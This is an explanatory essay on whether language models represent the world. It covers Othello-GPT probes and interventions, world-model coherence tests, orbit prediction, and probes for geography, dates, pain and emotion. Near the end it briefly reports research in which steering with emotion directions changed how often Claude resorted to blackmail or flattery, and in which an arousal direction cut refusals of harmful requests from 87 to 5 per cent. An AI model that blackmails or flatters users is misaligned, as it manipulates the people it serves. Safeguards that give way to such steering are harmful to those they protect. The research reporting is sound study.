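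The case for content about the world is stronger for a model that controls a robot than for a text-only model, but it depends on what the training feedback measures. If training only compares the robot's movements with recorded ones, the feedback is about the recordings, and the same problem arises as with text. If the robot tries to lift a cup and training rewards it only when the cup leaves the table, the position of a real cup affects which weights training produces.

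### Are images and bodies enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to represent the world. They aren't necessary if fine-tuning on text can select states for carrying information about facts. To show that images and a body aren't sufficient, an earlier version of the paper describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict the next moment of recordings from devices that capture everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives. The model's states for the word "football" would have rich links to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of kicking a ball, but its task would still be to predict recordings.

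SayCan, for example, uses a language model to break an instruction into simple steps, which a robot then carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights. Connecting the model to the robot therefore gives the model's states no new functions, so on this account they represent nothing new.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion about CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, is less convincing. They consider it a poor candidate for having content about the world because its training doesn't seem to provide functions that involve the world. But a dog in front of a camera helps explain both the image and the caption. If training a model to predict text efficiently can favour states that track the facts behind the text, then training it to match images with captions efficiently should be able to favour states that track the dog.

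Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that the simplest minds do this without any representational content. If so, no training history could make up for the lack of such an encounter. This may be a reasonable view of what it takes for the world to mean something to a creature, but Coelho Mollo and Millière make the narrower claim that a state can be about uranium without the system understanding or caring about it.

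### Do language models satisfy every theory?

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes that recover the Othello board from a network's activations |
| The states affect what the system does | Interventions that change the moves the Othello network predicts |
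| The system reasons in familiar ways | GPT-4's judgments about whether an object counts as a mop or a pencil, which resemble people's |
| The structure of the states mirrors the world | GPT-3's answers about colours and directions |
| The states come from a process of selection | Training that reduces the loss |

In the experiment on directions, GPT-3 received grids of 0s containing a single 1 and had to locate the 1. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, it could also identify southerly and westerly ones. Goldstein and Levinstein infer that it had a network of related concepts and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

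They acknowledge evidence against their view. For example, some models that have learned that A is B fail to conclude that B is A. They also accept that some of the conditions are matters of degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them, but they think language models meet them much more fully.

Goldstein and Levinstein's argument about selection is one of the weaker parts of their case. It shows that a network's weights can have the function of reducing prediction error, which Butlin could accept. Elsewhere, they suggest that representing physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. This is a reason training might select states about physics, but it isn't evidence that training has done so.

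A larger problem is that the evidence for different conditions comes from different systems. The Othello network provides the best evidence about information and causes, but it isn't a general language model. The evidence about structure comes mainly from GPT-3's answers and from the way other models arrange their internal states for colour words. Neither shows that a model used the relations between its states. On a theory like Shea's, the same state has to carry the information and help explain how the system performs its task, so meeting the conditions in separate systems isn't enough. Researchers would have to show both for Llama-2's latitude state, and rule out that its correlation with word patterns explains the model's success more directly than its correlation with latitude does.

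## Othello-GPT: a map of the board or a collection of rules?

Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves, comes closest to meeting several of these conditions at once. People who think researchers have read too much into probes and interventions often cite it too.

### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose Black has a disc on C4, White has discs on D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. Black can play F4, which turns D4 and E4 black. A later move may turn them white again, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

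In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "F4". They gave the network neither the rules nor any indication that the tokens named squares on a board. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

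When the version trained on random games was tested on games it hadn't seen, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

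They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. A small neural network used as a probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong in the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained network, which makes it unlikely that the probe was computing the board state on its own.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one chosen square had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting an error for each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it left out. Predictions unaffected by the change would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, but the network averaged 0.12. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could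 reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Beckmann and Queloz retell a thought experiment that Li used to explain the result. A crow has often heard people call out their Othello moves, and one day it starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone then finds that the crow has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the current game. The intervention is like swapping one of the seeds and hearing the crow call out moves that are legal on the altered grid.

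### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes succeed when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This change raised accuracy in the best layer from about 75 to 99.6 per cent.

The colour of a disc follows from its owner and whose turn it is:

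| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

If the network encodes the owner and the turn along separate directions, a linear probe can't read the colour, for the same reason it couldn't read the earlier property that held when exactly one of two units was active.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's moves by adding a direction to its activations. When they flipped a disc this way, the network made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, it made 0.02 errors.

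If being decodable is enough for something to be represented, the network represents both colour and ownership. Shea's theory gives a reason to prefer ownership. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in terms of "mine" and "yours", whereas a correlation with colour explains legal play only if we also specify whose turn it is.

The same "mine" direction works on both players' turns, although it corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. Some of the network's attention heads also respond only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. This is evidence that the network represents discs by owner rather than by color. The interventions alone don't show this, because changing a disc from black to white at a given moment also changes who owns it.

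Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Egan would agree. But the observer's choice of labels doesn't affect which direction can be edited to change the predicted moves correctly on both players' turns, so the network itself provides some grounds for choosing between the labels.

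### Do the states meet Shea's conditions?

The version trained on random games has a fairly clear task. Since the games followed no strategy, the network could do little better than spread its predictions over the legal moves. Training therefore favoured weights that produced legal moves, and the network produces them reliably, even in games that begin with an opening it has never seen. The championship version has a different task because it was trained to predict what strong players do. Li and colleagues found that its predictions depended on many squares that had no bearing on whether the move was legal.

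The correlation with each square is also strong. Whether it explains legal play directly depends on what else the states correlate with. For example, they correlate with the order of the moves. But different orders can lead to the same board, where the same moves are legal, so the order helps explain legal play only because it determines the board.

A more serious rival account is that the states represent which moves are legal, not what is on each square. As with ALCOVE, this explains less than a two-step account, which goes from past moves to squares and then from squares to legal moves. Changing one square often changes whether several moves are legal, and the network's predictions change as the rules require.

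This account is incomplete late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found that the network often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could recover the whole board. The network may be able to use simpler clues when few squares are empty. But interventions on the board representation still worked at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position, so the network seems to use both the board representation and these simpler clues.

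The evidence that it exploits relations *among* squares is weaker. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure behind the 192 separate directions in a linear probe, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead learns one list of numbers $r_s$ for each square and one list $f_c$ for each state: mine, yours or empty. It computes a grid of numbers $B$ from the network's activations and scores each combination by

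$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

A high score means that square $s$ is in state $c$. This probe was about 99 per cent accurate and had 56,582 adjustable numbers, while the linear probe had 98,304. The lists for the squares formed a pattern that reflected the rows and columns of the board. When the researchers used the probe to edit the board, the network's predicted moves changed as they should, with almost no errors.

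So the directions for different squares share a structure that looks somewhat like a board. But the interventions changed the state of a square and left its relations to other squares alone, so they don't show causal sensitivity to those relations. A better test would make the directions for two distant squares more alike, without changing the state of either square, and check whether the network began to treat them as neighbours. The resemblance to a board is weak evidence by itself, since Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid in probes trained on an untrained network.

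The network has to respond to lines of squares, because they determine which moves are legal. But it could do this with a separate unit for each line, such as one that detects an opponent's disc on D4 between an empty E4 and a friendly C4. The weights would then encode the fact that the squares are in a line, and the network would not need any relation between its states for those squares. On present evidence, Shea's theory better supports the claim that the network represents individual squares than the claim that it has a map of the board.

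### What is the world when there is no board?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the target of the network's representation to be the dynamics of the game, in which each move turns one board configuration into the next. A convention connects the tokens to squares. The 20 million random games follow these dynamics even though nobody placed any discs, which might make it seem odd to say that the network represents the world.

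This seems right, and a representation can still be right or wrong about a target that isn't a physical object. A spectator can be wrong about the score in a tennis match, for example. In Othello, the moves and the rules determine whether the disc on D4 belongs to the player about to move, whether or not there is a physical board.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, for example, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same moves can therefore produce different boards depending on the game. A direction found with a probe for one game worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the board in the other. This suggests that the network represents "this disc is mine" in much the same way, whichever game's rules put the disc there.

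In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the names of the squares in one of the two games. The directions for the two games then looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation of the activation space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. The network had learned the same structure under both sets of names.

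These contents can only be so specific. If we exchanged the rows and columns of an Othello board, every legal game would still be legal. The token "C5" could therefore have named the square we call E3, and the training games would have been just as likely. Only human convention determines which of the two physical squares the network's state is about. Shea's theory is compatible with this indeterminacy because the network's success doesn't depend on which square it is.

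Othello is also an unusually favourable case for learning from text, because a record of legal moves can't be wrong about the board. The experiments show that a network trained on sequences of tokens can represent something other than those tokens, but not that it can represent facts that its text leaves open or gets wrong.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers trying to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT concluded that it probably works out the state of the board with many small rules, each covering one part of the board. One unit, for instance, becomes active when someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied, and it pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply anywhere else on the board. It is sometimes wrong, because the disc on B4 may belong to the other player, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

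The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal somewhere on the board. In just three of the layers, they found units whose activity closely matched about three quarters of these patterns. They described the network as a "bag of heuristics", but couldn't rule out that it also uses a more general method.

The design of the network may partly explain this. A person tracks the game by updating the board after every move, so a game of 60 moves takes 60 updates. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't repeat the same calculation in this way. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the whole board, so it may have to combine many partial clues at once.

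These rules are compatible with the earlier findings. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which continues the search for such rules, still describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. The rules explain how the network carries out these steps.

Shea requires the correlation between a state and a square to have a single underlying reason. Dozens of different rules may affect Othello-GPT's state for D4, but they share a reason, because training kept them for how well they together tracked who held D4. In the green example, by contrast, unrelated causes linked green to danger in meat and in leaves. People also judge distance from several clues, including shadows and the angle between their eyes, and their brain states can still represent distance.

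The patchy rules are therefore a reason to doubt that the network has a single, general model of the game, but no reason to deny that it represents squares. A general model would apply one rule for flipping discs everywhere, whereas the network's rule for A4 doesn't help it when someone plays A5.

### How coherent does a world model have to be?

Researchers often ask whether Othello-GPT has a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors a domain and guides the system's behaviour in it. They disagree about how much this requires. Chawla and colleagues require only a representation from which the current state of the process that produced the data can be reconstructed. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, also require the rules by which states change. A network that accurately represented the state of every square would meet the first definition even if it had no general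 representation of the rules.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard based only on behaviour. A network recovers a world if, after any sequence of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that are valid from the resulting state. High accuracy on the next move isn't enough, because a program can achieve it without keeping track of the board. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that always gives each column an equal chance will choose legally in more than 99 per cent of positions.

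They therefore tested whether networks allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different ones after sequences that lead to different states. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's move with the legal move it had ranked lowest.

Besides the two versions of Othello-GPT, they tested networks trained on directions for journeys through Manhattan. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

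| Training data | Same state treated alike | Valid continuations that tell two states apart recognised | Games or routes still valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 98 | 100 | 99 |

The Manhattan networks nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the random-route network's map of the city from its directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. It was much less accurate than a map drawn from correct directions to which random mistakes had been added at the same rate. A network can therefore carry accurate information about the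 current location without having a coherent map of how places connect.

The championship version of Othello-GPT shows the same gap. A probe recovered the board from the network with an error of only about 9 per cent, but the network failed the coherence tests badly. This may be partly because it was trained to predict expert play, which makes it likely to reject legal but bad moves. That doesn't explain why it also failed after detours, where it only had to keep making legal moves.

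However, the version trained on random games passed all the tests almost perfectly, and the 2024 analysis described this kind of network as a bag of heuristics. Many local rules can therefore produce behaviour that fits the whole game, even if no part of the network encodes the game's rules in a general form. Any claim that these tests show Othello-GPT is incoherent needs to specify the version.

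Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models, including Llama-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples, and that the models learned similar features. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but these results don't show whether each model uses those features coherently.

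### From orbits to Newton's laws

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets by treating them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces behind those paths. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the forces behind them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

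They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different and meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. One had the force vary with the sine of $r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

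*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting values, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions. It learned this imperfectly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions each was given. When a network was given only two past positions, linear probes accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the forces. With 100 positions, the forces were harder to decode, but the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The networks given more past positions made better long-range predictions.

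This suggests that a network without Newton's laws may still represent something real about an orbit, such as its shape. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes in a simplified setting, so they haven't shown that their networks use either the forces or the ellipses. Their results also don't show that the original network had a hidden model of ellipses.

The 2025 study also tested newly trained Othello networks, whose top predictions were legal moves about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board received the same label. Earlier training on Othello did not help the transformer do this, and made it worse at telling different boards apart, especially when both allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another kind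 of network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

These networks seem to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed to find legal moves. On Shea's theory, some of their states might therefore represent less than a full board. But a network that doesn't use the board when learning a new task may still use it in its original one. Interventions on the original task are better evidence about what the states represent there.

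### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026) explains in *Map Users and Mapmakers* why these questions can have different answers. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. They would give the same correct answers to every question about those places, including new ones. Suppose both then receive reports of which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different network of six places. One system might build a new map from the reports, while the other could use only its old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference.

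Wu applies this to an argument by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited Othello-GPT in 2023 as evidence that language models build world models and have some understanding of the world. Wu accepts that the network has a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. It doesn't follow that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced Othello-GPT's representation, and the ability to produce such representations may belong to the training process rather than the trained network. Even the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games only had to identify which of the two was being played.

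Gupta and Pruthi raise a different doubt about Ng's conclusion. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone who sets it to test 641 notices that a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can be used to show that none of that domino's neighbours fell, and to trace the causes further back. But the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any particular domino.

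They find the same gap in mathematics and physics. Someone can check every step of a proof without understanding why they come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

A defender of world models could add "641 is prime" to the list of states that a model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a world model can include any abstract fact, the idea explains less and becomes harder to refute. This is a fair warning about stretching the term, but it isn't a reason to think that networks can't represent abstract facts. An internal state could correlate with whether a number is prime and help the network perform its task.

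A person could track every disc in Othello and list every legal move without knowing that the aim is to finish with more discs than the opponent. The version of Othello-GPT with the most coherent behaviour was trained on random games, which contain almost no evidence of that aim. It therefore had little chance to learn the aim, but it can still represent which player holds a square such as D4.

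## Places, dates and emotions in language models: the world or word associations?

A language model could learn the latitude of Paris from the words that people tend to write near "Paris", because the latitude never changes. Who holds square D4 in a game of Othello can change with every move, so a model can't work it out from fixed associations with the token "D4". Results about places, dates and feelings are therefore harder to interpret than results about Othello, even though they come from more capable models.

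### What researchers have decoded

Colour was one of the first cases studied. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether colours that look alike to people also produce similar activations in models trained only on text. They took 18 common English colour terms from a survey in which people named 330 colour samples. For each pair of terms, they measured how alike the colours look and how alike the activations are, then compared the two sets of similarities. The best layer of BERT scored 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both sets rank the pairs in the same order. Shuffling the colours removed the relation.

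They ran the same comparison on *static word embeddings*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from which words occur near it in a large body of text. "Bank" has the same list whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. One such embedding, fastText, scored 0.23, almost as high as BERT. The match was also weaker for colour terms that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". So even in 2021 there was evidence that part of the colour space is present in how people combine words.

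Gurnee and Tegmark had much more data. Besides the latitude formula, they fitted formulas for when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared. For the largest Llama-2 model, these accounted for between 75 and 89 per cent of the variation. They also tested whether the model might encode only which country a place is in. They left one country at a time out of the fitting, then used the formula to predict where that country's places were. The predictions tended to be in the right direction relative to everything else but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned something like coordinates, and suggest that the formula had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

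The most ambitious claims concern feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. As Barenholtz describes the method, the model wrote short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations and dialogue. For each emotion $e$, the researchers then calculated a direction:

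$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}_{\text{others}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the model's average activation over stories about that emotion, and $\bar{h}_{\text{others}}$ is the average over stories about the rest. The researchers also removed directions that vary in neutral dialogues. The resulting directions predicted what characters felt in new contexts, and the researchers concluded that these directions encode emotion concepts. They call these "functional emotions", without implying that the model feels anything.

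### The same tests without a network

Barenholtz tested how much of this evidence word associations could produce by themselves. For four published cases, covering places, dates, pain and emotions, Barenholtz replaced the model's activations with static word embeddings and used the same kind of probe as before. "Caspian Sea", for example, became the average of the embeddings for "Caspian" and "sea", with no network processing the name.

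For places and dates, Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's own data, with 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. The measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

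| Source of the numbers | $R^2$ for coordinates | $R^2$ for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec (static) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText (static) | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, smallest to largest model | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

The words associated with a place's name can together give a lot of information about which part of the world it is in, even if none of them states a coordinate. Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose embeddings are most similar to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were associated with British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western places with American universities and cities. Southern places were associated with words such as "dengue".

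The static embeddings also overlap with what the probe finds in Llama-2. Barenholtz took the activations of the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, and removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the static embeddings. The probe's $R^2$ for the coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same share of the variation in random directions made almost no difference.

### The right country, or the right place within it?

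Llama-2 still does much better than the static embeddings, but a high $R^2$ can come from sorting things into the right groups, without anything resembling a map or a timeline. Most of the variation in coordinates is between countries, so predicting the average position of a country's places for every place in it would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, knowing the century of death is enough for an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00.

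To test for finer structure, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, and correlated what was left:

$$r = \text{corr}\left(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{country}},\; y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{country}}\right)$$

Suppose a formula puts Lille at 47 degrees north, Paris at 46 and Marseille at 45. All three cities are in the wrong place, but the formula does well on this test because their order is right. A formula that uses only the country scores 0.

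Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no model ordered the historical figures well, and Llama-2-7B scored only 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2-7B's advantage is mostly in finding the right country or century, as we would expect if it had simply learned richer word associations.

Another of Barenholtz's results suggests this conclusion is too strong for places. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, a new probe's scores within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Presumably the original probe reduced its error mainly by getting the country right and neglected smaller differences within countries. Removing the static embeddings' contribution as well lowered the scores only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore carries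 more information about where places are within their countries than the usual probe reveals, and much of it isn't linearly available from the static embeddings. This information could still come from associations, since texts about Bavarian towns share words that texts about other German towns don't, but the evidence that the model represents how places are arranged within countries is better than the headline comparison suggests.

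Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probe's training data. Every set of numbers, including Llama-2's, then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This is evidence against the probe having found a map already laid out like a globe. It is weaker evidence against the model having any map at all, because a probe trained without African places has to extrapolate the conversion from the model's coordinates to ours. If the model's arrangement is curved, a linear probe could locate those places badly even if Africa is sensibly placed relative to the other continents in the model.

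### Which Georgia?

An average of word lists can't distinguish the country of Georgia from the American state. Llama-2 may be able to distinguish them using the rest of a name, such as "Atlanta, Georgia", so part of its advantage may come from identifying the place a name refers to.

Barenholtz tested this with *entity vectors*, which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed list of numbers. An algorithm computes the list from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The two Georgias therefore have different lists, but no network interprets their names in context. The table covers only places and people that have an entity vector, and these are easier for every method.

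| Source of the numbers | $R^2$ for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | $R^2$ for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged words from the same Wikipedia text | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia for places and are about as good as Llama-2 for years of death in terms of $R^2$. But their median error for places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's, so they recover only a rough map. Because $R^2$ squares the errors, a few very large ones can outweigh many accurate predictions.

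The comparison also favors the entity vectors, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to work that out from the name. The vectors and the list of places also both come from Wikipedia. The vectors show that fixed associations can contain this much geographic information once someone has identified what the name refers to, but not that Llama-2 relies on such associations.

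### Pain and emotion

In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction for pain in 25 language models. Their examples included "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" and comparison sentences about fear, sadness and other states. Barenholtz scored static embeddings by how often a random pain sentence ranks above a random comparison sentence, where 50 per cent is chance. The embeddings scored 85 to 88 per cent on sentences left out of the fitting, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models.

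Static embeddings' scores fell sharply, to between 66 and 71 per cent, when the alternative to pain was an intense *positive* experience. The direction still separated the two in every language model. Word associations apparently work well for detecting intense or unpleasant experiences, but less well for telling agony from exhilaration.

Barenholtz couldn't get the emotion stories that Claude had written, so the study uses 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model wrote under the same instructions. Averaged word embeddings gave the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories on new topics, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Even directions built from the emotion words alone were right 28 to 33 per cent of the time.

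This makes the ban on naming the emotion a weaker safeguard. In one of the original stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story never calls him desperate, but it uses many of the words that people write near "desperate". Because the embeddings and Claude's activations were tested on different stories, comparing their results doesn't show how much better the activations are. Barenholtz also notes that averaged embeddings can't be tested on Sofroniew and colleagues' scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. The results from those scenarios are harder to explain by vocabulary.

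### Pushing cities around

A static embedding produces no answers, so it can't be a baseline for experiments that change a model's activations and observe what it does. Barenholtz leaves causal evidence out of the comparison for this reason.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to provide such evidence for geography. They gave GPT-Neo, a small language model, prompts saying that a city "is located in the country of" and left it to continue. In a middle layer, they repeatedly adjusted the activations for the city's name:

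$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

$L$ measures how far a probe's reading of the activations is from the city's true coordinates. Each step therefore changes the activations so that the probe's reading moves closer to those coordinates, and reversing the sign moves it further away.

After 80 steps towards the true coordinates, the model named the right country only 0.18 percentage points more often, while 80 steps away from them lowered its accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could not help much.

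The large fall shows that these activations matter, but it is poor evidence that the model relies on coordinates, because pushing activations further from a target may simply damage them. Chen and colleagues compared their method with random noise, which had no effect, but they report this only for a separate classifier they had trained to name countries from the model's last layer. With that classifier, they also pushed Tokyo's activations towards Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not enough to change the answer. This result is more informative because the scores moved in the expected direction, but it concerns the classifier's output rather than the language model's.

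Gurnee and Tegmark have some causal evidence of their own. They found single units in Llama-2 that respond to a place's location, switched them off one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one unit, most of the ten worst cases involved Europe, such as predicting "Europe" after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in". For another, all ten were about climate.

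The climate unit is a real example of the problem with latitude and temperature. The model might use location to predict climate, or the unit might carry information about climate and only correlate with location. London and Calgary lie at about the same latitude but have very different winters, so comparing pairs of cities like these could help separate the two explanations.

Newer work on space has better controls. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that removing the most important spatial features lowered a model's accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation tasks and by 14.5 per cent on following spatial instructions, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. These tasks are closer to Othello than to geography, because the answers depend on the situation described in the prompt. The results therefore support the claim that models can use spatial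 information, but not the claim that they use geographical facts such as the latitude of Paris.

### From countries to capitals

The vector that turns countries into capitals comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They checked which word GPT2-Medium, another small language model, would produce if it stopped at each layer. For a question about the capital of Poland, the leading candidate at layer 18 was "Poland", and adding the vector changed it to "Warsaw" at layer 19.

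To test the vector on other countries, they inserted it while the model processed a repeating pattern of three unrelated words followed by "China". The pattern doesn't mention capitals, and the model would normally continue it with "China". Adding the vector made it produce "Beijing" instead. Across all the countries they tested, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place among the model's candidates to third, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. They suggest that the vector often had no effect because the model had only weak associations between less familiar countries and their capitals.

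This is good evidence that the model has a general operation for getting from a country to its capital. But Merullo and colleagues found that the same method also works for relations between words. It works for putting a word in capital letters, where the right answer came first in 53.5 per cent of cases, and to some extent for putting a verb in the past tense. The operation also seems to work only for one-to-one relations, the kind that static embeddings capture well. So an experiment can show that a model uses a relation without showing whether the relation holds between places or between their names.

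### Steering by emotion

Steering raises the same difficulty. Barenholtz reports that steering with Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions affected how often Claude resorted to blackmail or flattered users. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation of such effects based only on vocabulary.

They looked for two directions in several smaller models, one for how pleasant an emotion is (valence) and one for how intense it is (arousal). Adding the valence direction made the models' writing more positive, and subtracting it made the writing more negative. The arousal direction also affected whether the models refused requests. On one set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 87 to 5 per cent as arousal increased. Random directions had no systematic effect.

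Sun and colleagues call their explanation *lexical mediation*. Refusals usually contain words such as "can't" and "sorry", while agreement often starts with "sure" or "here". These two groups of words lie in different parts of the space that the two directions define. Steering may therefore make a refusal more likely simply by making "sorry" more likely. If so, the directions do control behaviour, but we don't need to suppose that they represent how anyone feels.

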